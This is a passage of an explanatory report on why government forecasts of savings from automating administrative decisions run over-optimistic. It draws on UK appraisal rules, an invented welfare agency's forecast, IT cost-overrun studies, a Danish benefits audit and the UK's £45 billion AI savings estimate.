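# Why official forecasts of benefits from automating decisions tend to be too optimistic

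## What an official benefits forecast contains

A benefits forecast is an official estimate of what a project will save or improve. Officials write it ex ante, before anyone has decided to go ahead. Its accuracy can be judged only ex post, once the system is in use and somebody has measured the results. Governments write such forecasts for roads and hospitals, and also for software that takes over decisions staff used to make, such as who gets a welfare payment, which invoice looks fraudulent and whom to investigate. The British government alone anticipates savings of £45 billion a year from digital transformation and artificial intelligence, according to *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to ‘up their game’* (Dunton, 2026).

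### From fixed rules to language models

The decisions in question are administrative decisions, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines as those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a permit and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. A decision is fully automated when the system makes it alone, and partially automated when the system contributes to it, such as by providing a score, a recommendation or a summary of the file, even if an officer makes the final decision.

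The oldest method uses fixed rules. A programmer writes the law's conditions into code (the applicant is over 18, lives in the province and earns less than the limit), and the same facts always produce the same answer. Canada's directive does not cover software that only applies a clear legal rule, because such software does not replace human judgment, but a benefits forecast has to include it because it still saves staff time.

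A scoring model, by contrast, is a statistical formula that scores each new case by how likely it is to involve some outcome, such as fraud, based on the features that went along with that outcome in past cases. Someone has to choose the score above which the agency acts. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also produces more false positives, which are people or cases flagged wrongly.

Language models, the newest of the three, are programs that read and write ordinary text. They can summarise a claimant's letters, draft a decision for an officer or, if the agency allows it, make the decision themselves. Agencies often combine methods. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) lists uses that British public bodies have adopted or considered, including copying details from application forms into case files and assessing which tax or social security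 cases need further checks.

The forecast saving depends heavily on whether an officer still signs off on each decision. If the system decides alone, the officer spends no time on the case. If an officer reads and signs a draft, the saving is smaller, and it shrinks further the more carefully the officer reads. A forecast double-counts the officer's time if it treats all of it as saved but also relies on the officer to catch the system's mistakes.

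### Who writes it and who approves it

The forecast is part of a business case, the document that weighs expected benefits against costs and risks to justify approval. British officials have to follow HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases for Projects and Programmes* (2026), which divides the document into five parts. The strategic case gives the reason for acting. The economic case contains most of the benefits forecast and compares the costs, benefits and risks of several options for society as a whole. The commercial case covers what to buy and from whom. The financial case covers whether the public bodies involved can afford the project, and the management case covers how to deliver it and check on it afterwards.

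The organisation that wants the project writes the business case. One official, the senior responsible owner, is accountable for developing it and then for delivering the project. This is sensible for accountability, but it means the estimate comes from people with a stake in the answer. HM Treasury recognises this danger and asks officials to start from a wide list of options so that nobody can rig the case towards a solution already chosen.

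Approval usually comes from inside the same department, from an investment committee of senior officials, the accounting officer (the official who answers to Parliament for the department's spending) or a minister. Under HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* (2026), the finance ministry reviews a project when its lifetime cost exceeds the department's delegated limit, or when it is novel, contentious or likely to set an expensive precedent. Even then, the review is desk-based by default, with a target of 28 days for a reply. If a project is in the government's major projects portfolio, a central authority also reviews it independently and its business case must be published, but entry to the portfolio normally requires a lifetime cost above £1 billion.

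Most systems for automating decisions would fall far below that. A £45 million project might never go outside its department for approval, unless the department's limit is low or somebody judges the project contentious. Central digital specialists also see fewer of these projects. Since April 2026, the Government Digital Service has taken a direct part in approvals mainly where spending exceeds the delegated limit, according to the UK government's *Digital Assurance Playbook*.

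A standard project goes through three rounds of approval. In the strategic outline case, the project team argues for change and narrows the options. In the outline business case, it analyses the shortlist, picks a preferred option and develops the benefit figures. It completes the full business case after procurement, when suppliers have quoted their prices. Reviewers examine the project before each approval and again before launch. In a final type of review, repeated throughout the life of the service, they check whether it is delivering the promised benefits.

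Because the forecast has three versions, anyone judging it later has to say which one they mean. The usual baseline is the estimate at the final decision to go ahead, which *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) also uses for its data on public investments. This is lenient because a project that doubled in price between the first version and the third can still look as if it came in on budget.

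The UK government's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* recommended funding technologies such as AI in stages, based on "demonstrated progress rather than speculative forecasts". Pilots of that approach began in September 2025, according to the UK government's *Changing how we fund digital work*. Staged funding makes the first forecast less decisive, but someone still has to estimate whether the first stage is worth paying for.

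### Benefits, costs and the ratio between them

Forecasts for automated decisions include three main kinds of benefit. The first is staff time, because officers spend fewer hours on each case. The second is better-targeted decisions, such as inspecting the premises most likely to be dangerous or helping the families most likely to need it. The third is money recovered from fraud or unpaid debt. Officials can also claim other benefits. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) provides methods for estimating digital benefits in business cases, and Global Government Forum's *UK outlines methods to quantify benefits of digital investment in government* (2026) mentions that these include a better experience for users, less spending on contractors and the avoided cost of cyber-attacks.

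A forecast may put a monetary value on a benefit that frees no money to spend. A cashable saving lets an agency cut a budget. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, uses the term "cash-releasing", which also covers extra income. Its standard example is efficiency savings that reduce labour costs. HM Treasury's guidance gives the redeployment of existing staff as a standard example of a benefit that releases no cash. Half an hour of an officer's time freed by automation can therefore count as either kind of benefit, depending on whether the agency reduces its labour costs or redeploys the officer.

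When an agency recovers an overpayment caused by honest error, the claimant loses exactly what the agency gains, so there is no net gain to society. The UK government's Green Book makes an exception for fraud. It does not count the fraudster's loss, so the recovery is a net gain. Officials who are unsure whether a payment was error or fraud have to assume fraud. This classification can change the economic case considerably, even though public finances gain either way.

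The forecast sets the benefits against the costs of building, running and maintaining the system. Officials should also include the cost of evaluating it and, for a fixed contract, of moving to another system at the end. The forecast excludes money already spent, because no decision can recover it. Redundancy pay counts in the financial case, which matters if the staff saving depends on people leaving.

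The Green Book distinguishes three costs of a risk: the damage when something goes wrong, the expense of putting it right and the expense of preventing it. The simplest way to include a risk in a forecast is to multiply its cost by its probability, so a 10% chance of a £20 million court settlement adds £2 million to the costs. This method works poorly for rare disasters, because small errors in a tiny probability make large differences to the result.

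Officials first discount future amounts by 3.5% a year, so £1,000 arriving in year five counts as £842 today. They then divide total benefits by total costs to get the benefit-cost ratio. A ratio of 2.0 means each pound of cost brings two pounds of benefit, while a ratio below 1.0 means the costs exceed the benefits that officials could price. Under British rules, officials may not reject a project merely because its ratio falls below some threshold, since important effects may have no price.

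### An invented agency and its forecast

Suppose an agency decides 1 million welfare claims a year. Each takes an officer 30 minutes, at £30 an hour, so the work costs £15 million a year. The agency proposes a system that will decide 80% of claims and leave the rest to officers. A scoring model will also flag 20,000 cases a year as possible fraud, and the agency expects half of the flags to be correct and each correct one to bring in £500.

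| Line of the forecast | Calculation | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | 80% of £15m | £12m | £60m |
| Fraud recovered | 20,000 × 50% × £500 | £5m | £25m |
| Total benefits | | £17m | £85m |
| Building the system | paid once | | £30m |
| Running the system | | £3m | £15m |
| Total costs | | | £45m |
| Benefit-cost ratio | £85m ÷ £45m | | about 1.9 |

The table leaves out discounting to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. With discounting, the ratio would be about 1.8 if the agency paid for the building work at the start and the benefits began a year later.

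Nothing in this forecast looks implausible, and an official might well approve it. But each line rests on several assumptions, which are worth writing down as questions.

1. Claims and their present cost. Will there still be a million claims once applying is easier? The National Audit Office warns that AI outside government can bring in more legitimate demand, and more poor-quality submissions as well. And would the agency have cut the 30 minutes anyway, with a better form?
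2. The 80%. Will the system finish these claims, or only start them? Are they average claims? If the easy 80% take 15 minutes each and the hard 20% take 90, the average is still 30, but automating the easy ones saves £6 million, not £12 million.
3. The £12 million. What happens to the freed time? It comes to 400,000 hours, or about 250 full-time posts at 1,600 hours a year. Will the agency's payroll shrink by 250 people, or will they do other work? How many hours will go on checking the system and hearing appeals?
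4. The quality of decisions. The forecast has no line for this, so it assumes that the system decides exactly as well as the officers did. Does it? If its predictions are better, will anyone act on them in a way that helps claimants?
5. The £5 million. Where did "half of them correct" come from? Who investigates 20,000 flagged cases, and on whose budget? Is £500 the sum the agency identifies or the sum it actually collects? How much of it would existing checks have found? Will the fifth year yield as much as the first?
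6. The other 10,000 flags. Each year the forecast expects 10,000 false positives and prices them at zero. What does a wrong accusation cost the person who receives it, and what does it cost the agency to put right?
7. The £30 million and the £3 million. Has anyone built a similar system for that price? Is the agency's data in the state the supplier expects? Do the running costs cover changes in the law, monitoring and new versions of the software?
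8. The five years. Does the full saving start on the first day? If launch slips by a year and the end date stays put, benefits fall to £68 million, costs to £42 million and the ratio to 1.6. If the system lasts ten years instead, the ratio rises to 2.8. Who chose five?

### Random error and bias

British appraisal rules require officials to test a preferred option by finding its switching values, the values at which an assumption would make the project no longer worth doing. The agency's switching values appear to leave a wide margin for error. If everything else holds, the ratio reaches 1.0 only when either the staff saving falls from £12 million a year to £4 million or building costs rise from £30 million to £70 million.

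Switching values are reassuring only if one thing goes wrong at a time. Suppose the staff saving is £9 million, a benefit shortfall of 25% (the share of the forecast benefit that did not arrive). Suppose also that fraud recoveries are half what the agency expected, and that building costs £42 million, a cost ratio of 1.4 (actual cost divided by forecast cost). Benefits over five years are then £57.5 million and costs are £57 million. Together, the three misses have used up almost the entire margin, even though none is near its own switching value.

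The chance that all three go the wrong way together depends on whether forecasters' errors are random or biased. A random error is as likely to fall on one side as the other, so a disappointing staff saving may be accompanied by lower costs than expected, and overruns and underruns across a department's hundred projects will roughly offset each other. Bias is a systematic lean in one direction. Flyvbjerg and Bester note that biases compound, whereas random errors tend to cancel out. If forecasters habitually overestimate benefits and underestimate costs, both mistakes inflate the forecast ratio of benefits to costs, and adding more projects to the portfolio does not help.

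The UK government assumes that forecasts tend to be too optimistic, so it requires officials to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates. This adjustment is meant to correct for optimism bias, an honest tendency to expect better results than similar projects have had. Deliberate overstatement, or an approval process that favours the highest estimates, would produce much the same pattern. The invented agency has not adjusted its estimates. It cannot work out how large the adjustment should be from its own spreadsheet or from any single project, because bias and bad luck look the same in one result. It would need to compare forecasts with results across a large number of finished projects.

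## How earlier forecasts for government IT turned out

Researchers have compared forecast and actual costs for several thousand finished IT projects. They have far less data on benefits, because few organisations check whether they made the promised savings. A system can be delivered on budget and save nothing, so accurate cost forecasts do not imply accurate benefit forecasts.

### Most projects near budget, a few far over it

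*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) draws on records of 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Roughly half came from US government agencies, through freedom of information requests, and the rest from companies willing to share their data. For 4,677 projects, the records include both an estimated and an actual cost. The estimates come from the final business case. The costs exclude maintenance and operation, so the results apply to the invented agency's £30 million for building the system but not to the £3 million a year for running it.

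| Projects | Number | Mean cost ratio | Median cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,677 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Public sector | 2,759 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Private sector | 1,748 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so about half the projects cost no more than their estimate. The mean was much higher, at 1.8, because a few projects went far over. The same figures would result if nine projects out of ten cost exactly what their agencies expected and the tenth cost nine times its estimate.

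Of the 4,677 real projects, 495 (about 11%) cost more than twice their estimate. Above that point, the ratios of actual to estimated cost follow a power law, a fat-tailed distribution in which extreme results are far more common than in a normal distribution. The researchers put its exponent at about 2.3. The share of these projects that exceed some higher ratio x is therefore (x/2)^−1.3, so each doubling of the ratio leaves about 41% of them. Out of 100 projects that cost more than double their estimate, about 41 should cost more than four times the estimate, 16 of those more than eight times, and 7 more than sixteen times. Under this power law, the average ratio for projects that cost more than double is 8.7, close to the nine in the example.

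The highest ratio in the dataset, 280, comes from a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found much the same tail of extreme overruns when they split the projects into three groups by size, so tiny projects like this one don't account for the whole pattern.

The mean of 1.8 is less reliable than the median. Above a ratio of about 7, the tail is so fat that no stable average exists, because larger samples keep adding extremes big enough to change it. The mean is correct for these 4,677 projects, but the next few thousand could easily have a mean of 1.5 or 3.

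Cost overruns and underruns were about equally common, but the overruns tended to be larger. A project can't underspend by more than 100%, but it can overspend by any amount, and the final business cases typically included a contingency of at most 15%. An official who correctly forecasts the most likely cost may therefore still fall far below the average cost.

The invented agency's switching value for building costs is £70 million, which is a ratio of about 2.3. On the fitted curve, about 9% of projects would exceed that ratio.

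The fat tail may arise because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. The researchers simulated a project with 300 components, where about half had no links and one was linked to 75 others. They gave a randomly chosen component an overrun and let it spread through the links. Over 5,000 runs, the total overruns had a tail similar in shape to the real one. This makes the explanation plausible, but nobody has tested it on actual projects, and the simulation assumes that an overrun spreads at full strength.

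*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) had already reported the same pattern in 1,355 much larger public-sector projects, with an average initial budget of $130 million. The typical project had no cost overrun, although it took 24% longer than planned. But 18% of projects went over budget by more than 25%, and the typical overrun among them was 130%. If costs followed the normal distribution that most risk models assume, fewer than 1% of projects would miss their budgets by so much. Projects that their own staff described as unique were three times as likely to be cost outliers.

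The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because the same two researchers worked on both and both datasets draw on US federal records. The zero overrun also makes some projects look more successful than they were. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that half of public IT projects in the previous four years had their budgets cut, by 75% on average. A project that underspends because its budget was cut has probably delivered less as well.

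### Disputed figures and missing projects

Much worse figures come from the Standish Group, a research firm whose *Chaos* reports classify IT projects as successful, challenged or failed. In its review of earlier literature, *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) lists an average cost overrun of 189% from an early Standish survey and 46% for 2010. These averages cover only projects that went over budget, so they aren't comparable with a mean for all projects.

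Academic critics mainly object that the sample in Standish's reports was skewed towards failures, that the firm disclosed little about how it collected its data, and that its categories were biased. Without knowing how the data were collected, an outsider cannot tell whether the fall from 189% to 46% came from a huge improvement in project management or from Standish surveying different people.

A review of ten surveys from 1984 to 2002 found a milder average overrun of about a third. Eveleens and Verhoef studied 867 projects at a single organisation and found a mean overrun of 286% but a median underrun of 38%. Their result, from a different team and different data, supports the pattern of many projects costing less than forecast and a few costing far more.

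*Cost and schedule overrun in Government IT projects. An empirical analysis* (2020) covers Danish national projects that went to a government council for risk assessment. On average, their cost overruns were much lower than those in earlier studies. The analysis uses the Heckman correction, a statistical adjustment for samples that are not random. An average from US federal agencies may therefore not apply to other countries, or to projects that outsiders have reviewed.

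The most serious gap is cancelled projects, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out because organisations tend not to record their final costs. Only 29 of the 367 firms they contacted agreed to share data, and firms that track their projects carefully probably run them better than most. Both problems make the published record look better than the true one.

A dataset of completed projects can miss the losses from abandoned ones, as a British example shows. In 1996 the Benefits Agency and Post Office Counters awarded a £1 billion contract for a new way of paying 17 million benefit recipients. When they abandoned the project in May 1999, the software was unfinished, and the latest forecast was that it would be three years late and 30% over budget. A 30% overrun would be unremarkable for an IT project, but the greater loss was that the system never went into use, which a cost ratio doesn't measure.

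### The Danish audit of benefits

Denmark has better public evidence on benefits than most countries because its ministries have to produce it. Since 2011 they have had to state each IT project's expected improvements as measurable benefits, calculated as the difference between scenarios with and without the project. One year after a project ends, the ministry has to report whether it achieved those benefits.

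In *Gevinstrealisering i statslige it-projekter* (2020), Rigsrevisionen, the Danish national audit office, examined 44 projects from 11 ministries, with combined budgets of about 1.7 billion kroner. It could compare expected benefits with later reports for 38 of the projects. These had 268 benefits in total, of which 63 were financial and had a value in kroner.

| What the ministries reported | Share of the 268 benefits | Value of the financial benefits | Share of that value |
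|---|---|---|---|
| Realised as planned | 37% | 172m kroner | 34% |
| Partly realised | 11% | 33m kroner | 6% |
| Not realised | 20% | 60m kroner | 12% |
| Not followed up | 32% | 246m kroner | 48% |

The last row includes projects whose ministries had not produced the required report, so the overall share of benefits fully realised is uncertain. It was 37% if none of the unchecked benefits arrived in full, and 69% if all of them did. Among the benefits that ministries checked, a little over half were fully realised.

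Ministries reached a verdict on financial benefits worth 265 million kroner. They judged that 172 million had been realised and another 33 million partly realised, so a rough estimate of the shortfall is 23% to 35%. This estimate excludes the other half of the money, on which ministries reached no verdict, and a ministry may be less keen to check a benefit that it suspects never came.

Even these figures are probably too favourable, because ministries could revise their targets until a project closed, when the system was finished and they had a fair idea of what it could do. Before the projects began, ministries expected financial benefits of 630 million kroner. By closure they had lowered this to 511 million, and the auditors measured success against the lower figure.

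The ministries also assessed their own results. Rigsrevisionen asked what evidence they had but did not measure the benefits again. Of the 91 benefits that ministries had reported as realised, only 18% had adequate documentation, and nobody had measured 23% after launch. The Ministry of Defence had forecast 1,944 additional recruits from a new recruitment system, measured an increase of 924, and still reported that it expected to have achieved the benefit. The tax ministry had forecast that another project would save 12.5 staff-years, but then measured the number of calls without explaining how calls related to staff-years.

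Poor documentation does not prove that a benefit is missing. Several ministries also objected that the auditors had applied standards they had not known about at the time. Rigsrevisionen replied that the government's project rules had always required a documented basis, including measurements before and after. Some benefits exceeded their forecasts. The police expected automatic number plate recognition to increase the number of plates they confiscated by 25%, but the number rose by 60%. Counting how many benefits were realised leaves out this excess, so it understates the total gain when some projects do much better than planned.

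The auditors examined the original basis for 113 forecast benefits and found adequate documentation for 5%. In a third of cases, the ministry had no documentation at all. In half, it had measured the starting point but had no data to support the improvement it expected. For example, the education ministry predicted that a new database would let it screen 85% more training grants in the first year, but it could not show how it had arrived at that figure.

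One explanation, from the council that reviews Danish government IT projects, is that ministries often began a project because the law had changed or an old system was obsolete, and then added financial benefits to justify it. The benefits in those business cases were therefore never serious predictions. Missing them does not make the project a mistake, since the ministry may have had to replace the system anyway.

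### The McKinsey and Oxford figures

In 2012, Bloch, Blumberg and Laartz reported in *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* that large IT projects, meaning those with an initial price above $15 million, delivered 56% less value than predicted. They worked for the consultancy McKinsey, which had worked with the University of Oxford to build a database of more than 5,400 projects.

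The average benefit shortfall was 17% for software projects and 133% for other IT projects. A shortfall of 133% would ordinarily mean that the average project left its owner worse off, though the article does not explain the figure. Software projects went further over budget, by 66% compared with 43% for other projects. A system that decides benefit claims is mostly software, so if any of these shortfalls applies to it, 17% is more relevant than the overall average of 56%.

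The published averages for costs and benefits are hard to reconcile. Software projects had an average cost overrun of 66% and other projects 43%, so the overall figure of 45% implies that software made up about a tenth of the projects. The average benefit shortfall was 17% for software and 133% for other projects, so the overall figure of 56% implies that software made up about two thirds. Either the benefit figures come from a different set of projects or the calculation weights them differently. The article gives no separate count of the projects with benefit data.

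A later McKinsey article, *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*, uses an enlarged database of more than 6,000 projects completed between 2001 and 2017 and puts the shortfall in benefits at 39%. The drop from 56% does not show that forecasts improved, because the earlier figure covers only large projects and the later one covers projects of every size. The article also gives the 39% in one place as the average for all IT projects, but in another seems to apply it only to those that missed their targets. If it applies only to those projects, the average shortfall across all projects would be about 22%, since 44% delivered their intended benefits.

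The article's claim that only one project in 200 meets its targets for budget, schedule and benefits has a similar problem. It reports that 59% of projects kept to budget, 47% finished on time and 7% did both. If those figures describe the same projects, at least 6% must have done both, because 59% and 47% add up to 106%. The reported 7% is close to that minimum, and would mean that almost nine in ten of the projects that kept to budget were late. It seems more likely that the percentages come from different groups of projects, perhaps because many records are incomplete.

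McKinsey found that almost none of the public-sector projects in the database had measured their benefits after completion. The 39% shortfall must therefore come almost entirely from private companies.

McKinsey also has a commercial interest here, since it sells help with large IT projects and the 2012 article recommends the firm's own method for avoiding the failures it describes. The numbers may still be right, but the database is proprietary, so outsiders can't check it to settle the questions above. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also tried to collect estimated and actual benefits for their academic study, but their published results cover only cost, schedule and effort.

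### Do public forecasts usually overstate benefits?

Public investments outside IT are a useful test because researchers have measured the benefits of many more of them. Flyvbjerg and Bester gathered data on 2,062 non-IT projects in eight categories, from dams to bus lines. They could compare actual with forecast benefits for 786 of these projects, usually in physical units such as passengers or vehicles.

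| Type of investment | Projects with benefit data | Actual benefits as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 20 | 99% |
| Roads | 532 | 96% |
| Bridges | 26 | 96% |
| Power plants | 23 | 94% |
| Dams | 84 | 89% |
| Tunnels | 23 | 81% |
| Rail | 74 | 66% |
| Bus rapid transit | 4 | 42% |
| All projects | 786 | 94% |

Flyvbjerg and Bester call the 94% average surprisingly good for an economic prediction, but roads make up two thirds of the sample. Weighting the eight project types equally lowers the average to 83%, though this gives four bus projects as much weight as 532 roads. The large shortfalls are concentrated in rail and bus rapid transit, and the bus figure is based on too few projects to be reliable.

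These results support the view that forecasts tend to be too optimistic, since average benefits did not exceed the forecast for any of the eight types. But they count against any general rule that officials exaggerate benefits by half. Among the 327 projects with data on both benefits and costs, benefits made up for the cost overrun in only about one in five.

One possible reason forecasters do so much better with roads than with railways is that a new road mostly serves people who already drive, while a new railway depends on people changing their habits. If so, a system for automating decisions might resemble the railway, because its savings depend on staff and claimants working differently. But this is an analogy, and it can't be tested with the dataset.

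Another objection, which draws on Norwegian public-sector cases, is that researchers measure too early, and that people give too much weight to short-term cost overruns and too little to benefits that arrive slowly or indirectly. An agency might spend its first year fixing faults and retraining staff and see savings only in the third. The Danish reports come one year after a project ends, and Flyvbjerg and Bester mostly use the first year of operation, so both could miss such gains.

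Transport projects that fell short of their forecasts in the first year tended to keep falling short. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, its trains carried 45% of the passengers forecast for the opening year, and traffic had not reached that forecast after 20 years. Nobody knows whether the same is true of government IT. Danish ministries expected 63 of their benefits to arrive after the one-year report, but Rigsrevisionen found that they later followed up on only 12% of them. They followed up on none of the financial benefits in this group, which were worth 74 million kroner. Late benefits may well exist, but an agency that includes them in a business case should say when they will arrive and who will measure them.

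The evidence on costs is strong enough to use for correcting forecasts. It covers thousands of projects, and in separate samples the typical project is close to budget while a minority go far over, although the exact average is uncertain. No comparable evidence exists for benefits. The Danish audit is good evidence that ministries often cannot show they achieved the benefits they forecast, but it covers only 44 projects in one country, and a third of the benefits went unchecked. A shortfall of about a quarter to a third is a fair estimate for the financial benefits that Danish ministries did check, but neither that figure nor McKinsey's 56% is a known rate for automated decisions.

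## Forecasting savings in staff time

The invented agency expects £60 million of its £85 million in benefits to come from staff time. It calculated that figure by multiplying the number of claims by the minutes of staff time saved on each and by staff pay. Governments use much the same method to estimate what AI could save across a whole public sector, but their estimates cover thousands of different tasks, and they know much less about each one.

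### From tasks to pounds

The UK government's framework for digital benefits, published in April 2026, gives officials a standard method. Officials list the jobs a tool will affect, identify the tasks it could automate or speed up, estimate how long staff spend on those tasks, and value the time saved at average pay. For national estimates, analysts also extrapolate from the jobs they studied to those they did not.

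Payroll records show what staff earn, and surveys can show roughly how they spend their day. But forecasters have to judge what share of a task a new tool will take over, and the forecast saving is proportional to that share. If an officer on £30 an hour spends ten hours a week reading medical letters, a tool that saves 20% of this time is worth £60 a week, and one that saves 60% is worth £180.

Labour economists have usually made this judgment by asking whether a task is routine, meaning that someone could write explicit rules for doing it. Analysts can now use a language model instead. The Government Digital Service used one to identify more than 1.5 million tasks in 200,000 civil service job descriptions and score each for how far current AI tools could automate it or help with it. Departments can download a version of the method that gives every task an exposure score between 0 and 1.

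If "drafts letters to claimants" has an exposure score of 0.6, the language model has rated AI as quite relevant to drafting letters. The score is easy to misread as a 60% saving in time, but nobody has timed officers doing the task.

The analysis put the potential savings at £6.3 billion a year, with £1.1 billion from cost reductions and £5.2 billion from productivity gains. The £1.1 billion is 5.3% of estimated spending on salaries, which implies that the salary bill is about £21 billion and the total saving would be about 30% of it. The framework equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would value an hour of a civil servant's time at £1,000. At £30 an hour, £5.2 billion would pay for about 173 million hours, or a year's work for 108,000 people. The error is presumably a slip, but it matters because officials are supposed to use the document to write business cases.

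### The £45 billion a year

Britain's best-known estimate is older. In January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) put the savings and productivity gains from full digitisation at more than £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public spending. Ministers later gave a breakdown, in an answer that Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) reproduces: £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. (The parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.)

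The £36 billion comes from an internal analysis of central government, the NHS and the police, which officials scaled up to the whole public sector. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports a letter in which the responsible minister, Feryal Clark, explained the method to the House of Commons science committee. According to the letter, the analysis estimated the maximum potential benefit, with a conservative lower figure of £36 billion and an upper bound of £72 billion. Even the lower figure is therefore an estimate of the most that could be gained rather than a cautious forecast of what will happen.

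The committee asked for more detail, and its chair, Chi Onwurah, said in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the department had described a method based on automating 100% of routine tasks. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which tasks count as routine. Officials classed 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior grade, as routine, and 48% of the work of executive officers, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told the committee that he did not know what a routine task was and was not sure the government did either. If only half of these tasks could be automated, the £36 billion would fall to £18 billion.

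Clark's letter gave no timeframe for the £45 billion estimate beyond "the long term", and ministers said in April 2025 that they were still working out how much investment achieving it would take. They expected a "sizable proportion" of the benefits to be cashable, but when a member of the House of Lords asked for the cashable part and a breakdown by department, they declined to give either. Parallel Parliament records their explanation that the figure was meant to highlight the value at stake, and that any project would need its own appraisal. By this account, the £45 billion is not a benefits forecast, although the technology secretary had presented it to the public as a "£45bn jackpot".

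Laura Gilbert, who used to run the government's AI incubator, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in March 2025 that the methodology she had seen behind some of these estimates was "perfectly good", although the result was "a guess". She said some gains would come early and easily, but much of the rest would come from many small projects. Each might take a year and a half to save 1% and use people who could have been doing something else. She wanted ministers to replace the overall estimate with a list of 15 to 25 specific things they would achieve, and to evaluate each one.

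Gilbert also pointed out that several organisations had reached roughly the same figure, but their agreement is less reassuring because they used similar methods. She disclosed that she had moved to a programme run jointly with the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that has published one of the similar estimates and was advising the department.

Richard Pope, a consultant who worked on the original GOV.UK website, told the same hearing that it is hard to digitise a paper service without saving money. He also warned that projects designed around savings tend to work badly for the public. He advised starting small and letting the savings follow, which is reasonable but doesn't help an official who has to estimate savings in a business case.

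The Treasury did not include the £45 billion in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for the following years. When asked why, the minister responsible called it a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The review instead required every department to find savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29. Davies put the total in the departments' efficiency plans at £8 billion or £9 billion, while Civil Service World's *NAO boss* gives £14 billion. Even the larger figure is less than a third of £45 billion, and it includes savings unrelated to technology.

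In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* listed "hype" as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the "supposed £45 billion" as its example. The committee argued that such projections damage the government's credibility, demoralise civil servants and encourage the belief that over-optimism will be rewarded. According to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government replied in October that its financial systems could not produce annual figures for this spending. Without those figures, nobody can calculate the return on the investment.

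The £45 billion is still a rough guide to where to look for savings, since it suggests that repetitive work matters far more than online channels. An official can't use it to support a particular project, or take a department's share of it as a target.

### Two other estimates

*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) takes a more cautious approach. This study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counts transactions, such as passport applications, instead of jobs. It estimates that central government handles about a billion transactions a year, of which 143 million are complex and repetitive. It rates 84% of these 143 million as highly automatable because the work consists largely of routine tasks.

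The researchers calculated that taking one minute off each complex transaction would save about 1,200 person-years of work, but they did not predict how much time automation would actually save. At £30 an hour, saving a minute on each transaction would be worth £72 million a year, and saving an hour would be worth £4.3 billion. Knowing that 84% of the transactions are highly automatable doesn't help an official judge which figure is closer, because a highly automatable transaction can still take an officer most of the time it takes now.

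The transaction counts are also uncertain. Only 118 of the 377 services in the study had recorded volumes, though these included most of the largest services. The researchers estimated the other volumes from web page visits. Services also changed so often that the researchers advised automating general procedures, such as checking identity, rather than individual services. A forecast of five years of savings from one service should allow for the chance that the government will redesign that service in year three.

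The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) converts saved time into money. It estimates that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of workers' time. It then excludes professions with severe shortages, such as nursing, on the grounds that time saved there would reduce unpaid overtime, not jobs. This leaves a saving of a sixth of workers' time, worth £41 billion a year, or £37 billion after running costs. A sixth of the public sector's £240 billion annual pay bill is £40 billion, so the £41 billion figure depends almost entirely on whether the estimate of a sixth is right.

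The institute is unusually clear that the government would have to cut about a million posts to realise the savings. It puts the benefit-cost ratio at 9 in the long run but 1.8 after the first five years, even with a quick rollout. The invented agency's ratio of 1.9 covers five years, so 1.8 is the fairer comparison.

| Estimate | What analysts judged | Result | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
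| Straub and colleagues | 143 million complex transactions | 84% highly automatable | Minutes saved on each |
| Tony Blair Institute | Tasks across the public sector | £41bn a year before costs | Whether ministers would cut a million posts |
| Automation part of the £45 billion | Routine tasks across the public sector | £36bn a year | Date, investment and cashable share |
| UK government framework | 1.5 million civil service tasks | £6.3bn a year | How well a score predicts time saved |

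A later Turing project estimated that generative AI could support 41% of public-sector working time (Werner, 2025, *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*). A forecaster who counts all of that time as saved will overstate the benefit several times over, because AI can support a task without saving all the time spent on it. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* notes that there is still no agreement on whether these gains are feasible or what they would cost.

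### What staff report and what researchers measure

These estimates are all made without observing anyone use the software. Trials do observe people using it, although many rely on asking them how much time they think they saved.

The largest is the UK's cross-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and in a survey they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The framework converts this into a year's work for 1,130 people. The conversion is correct, but people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without the tool.

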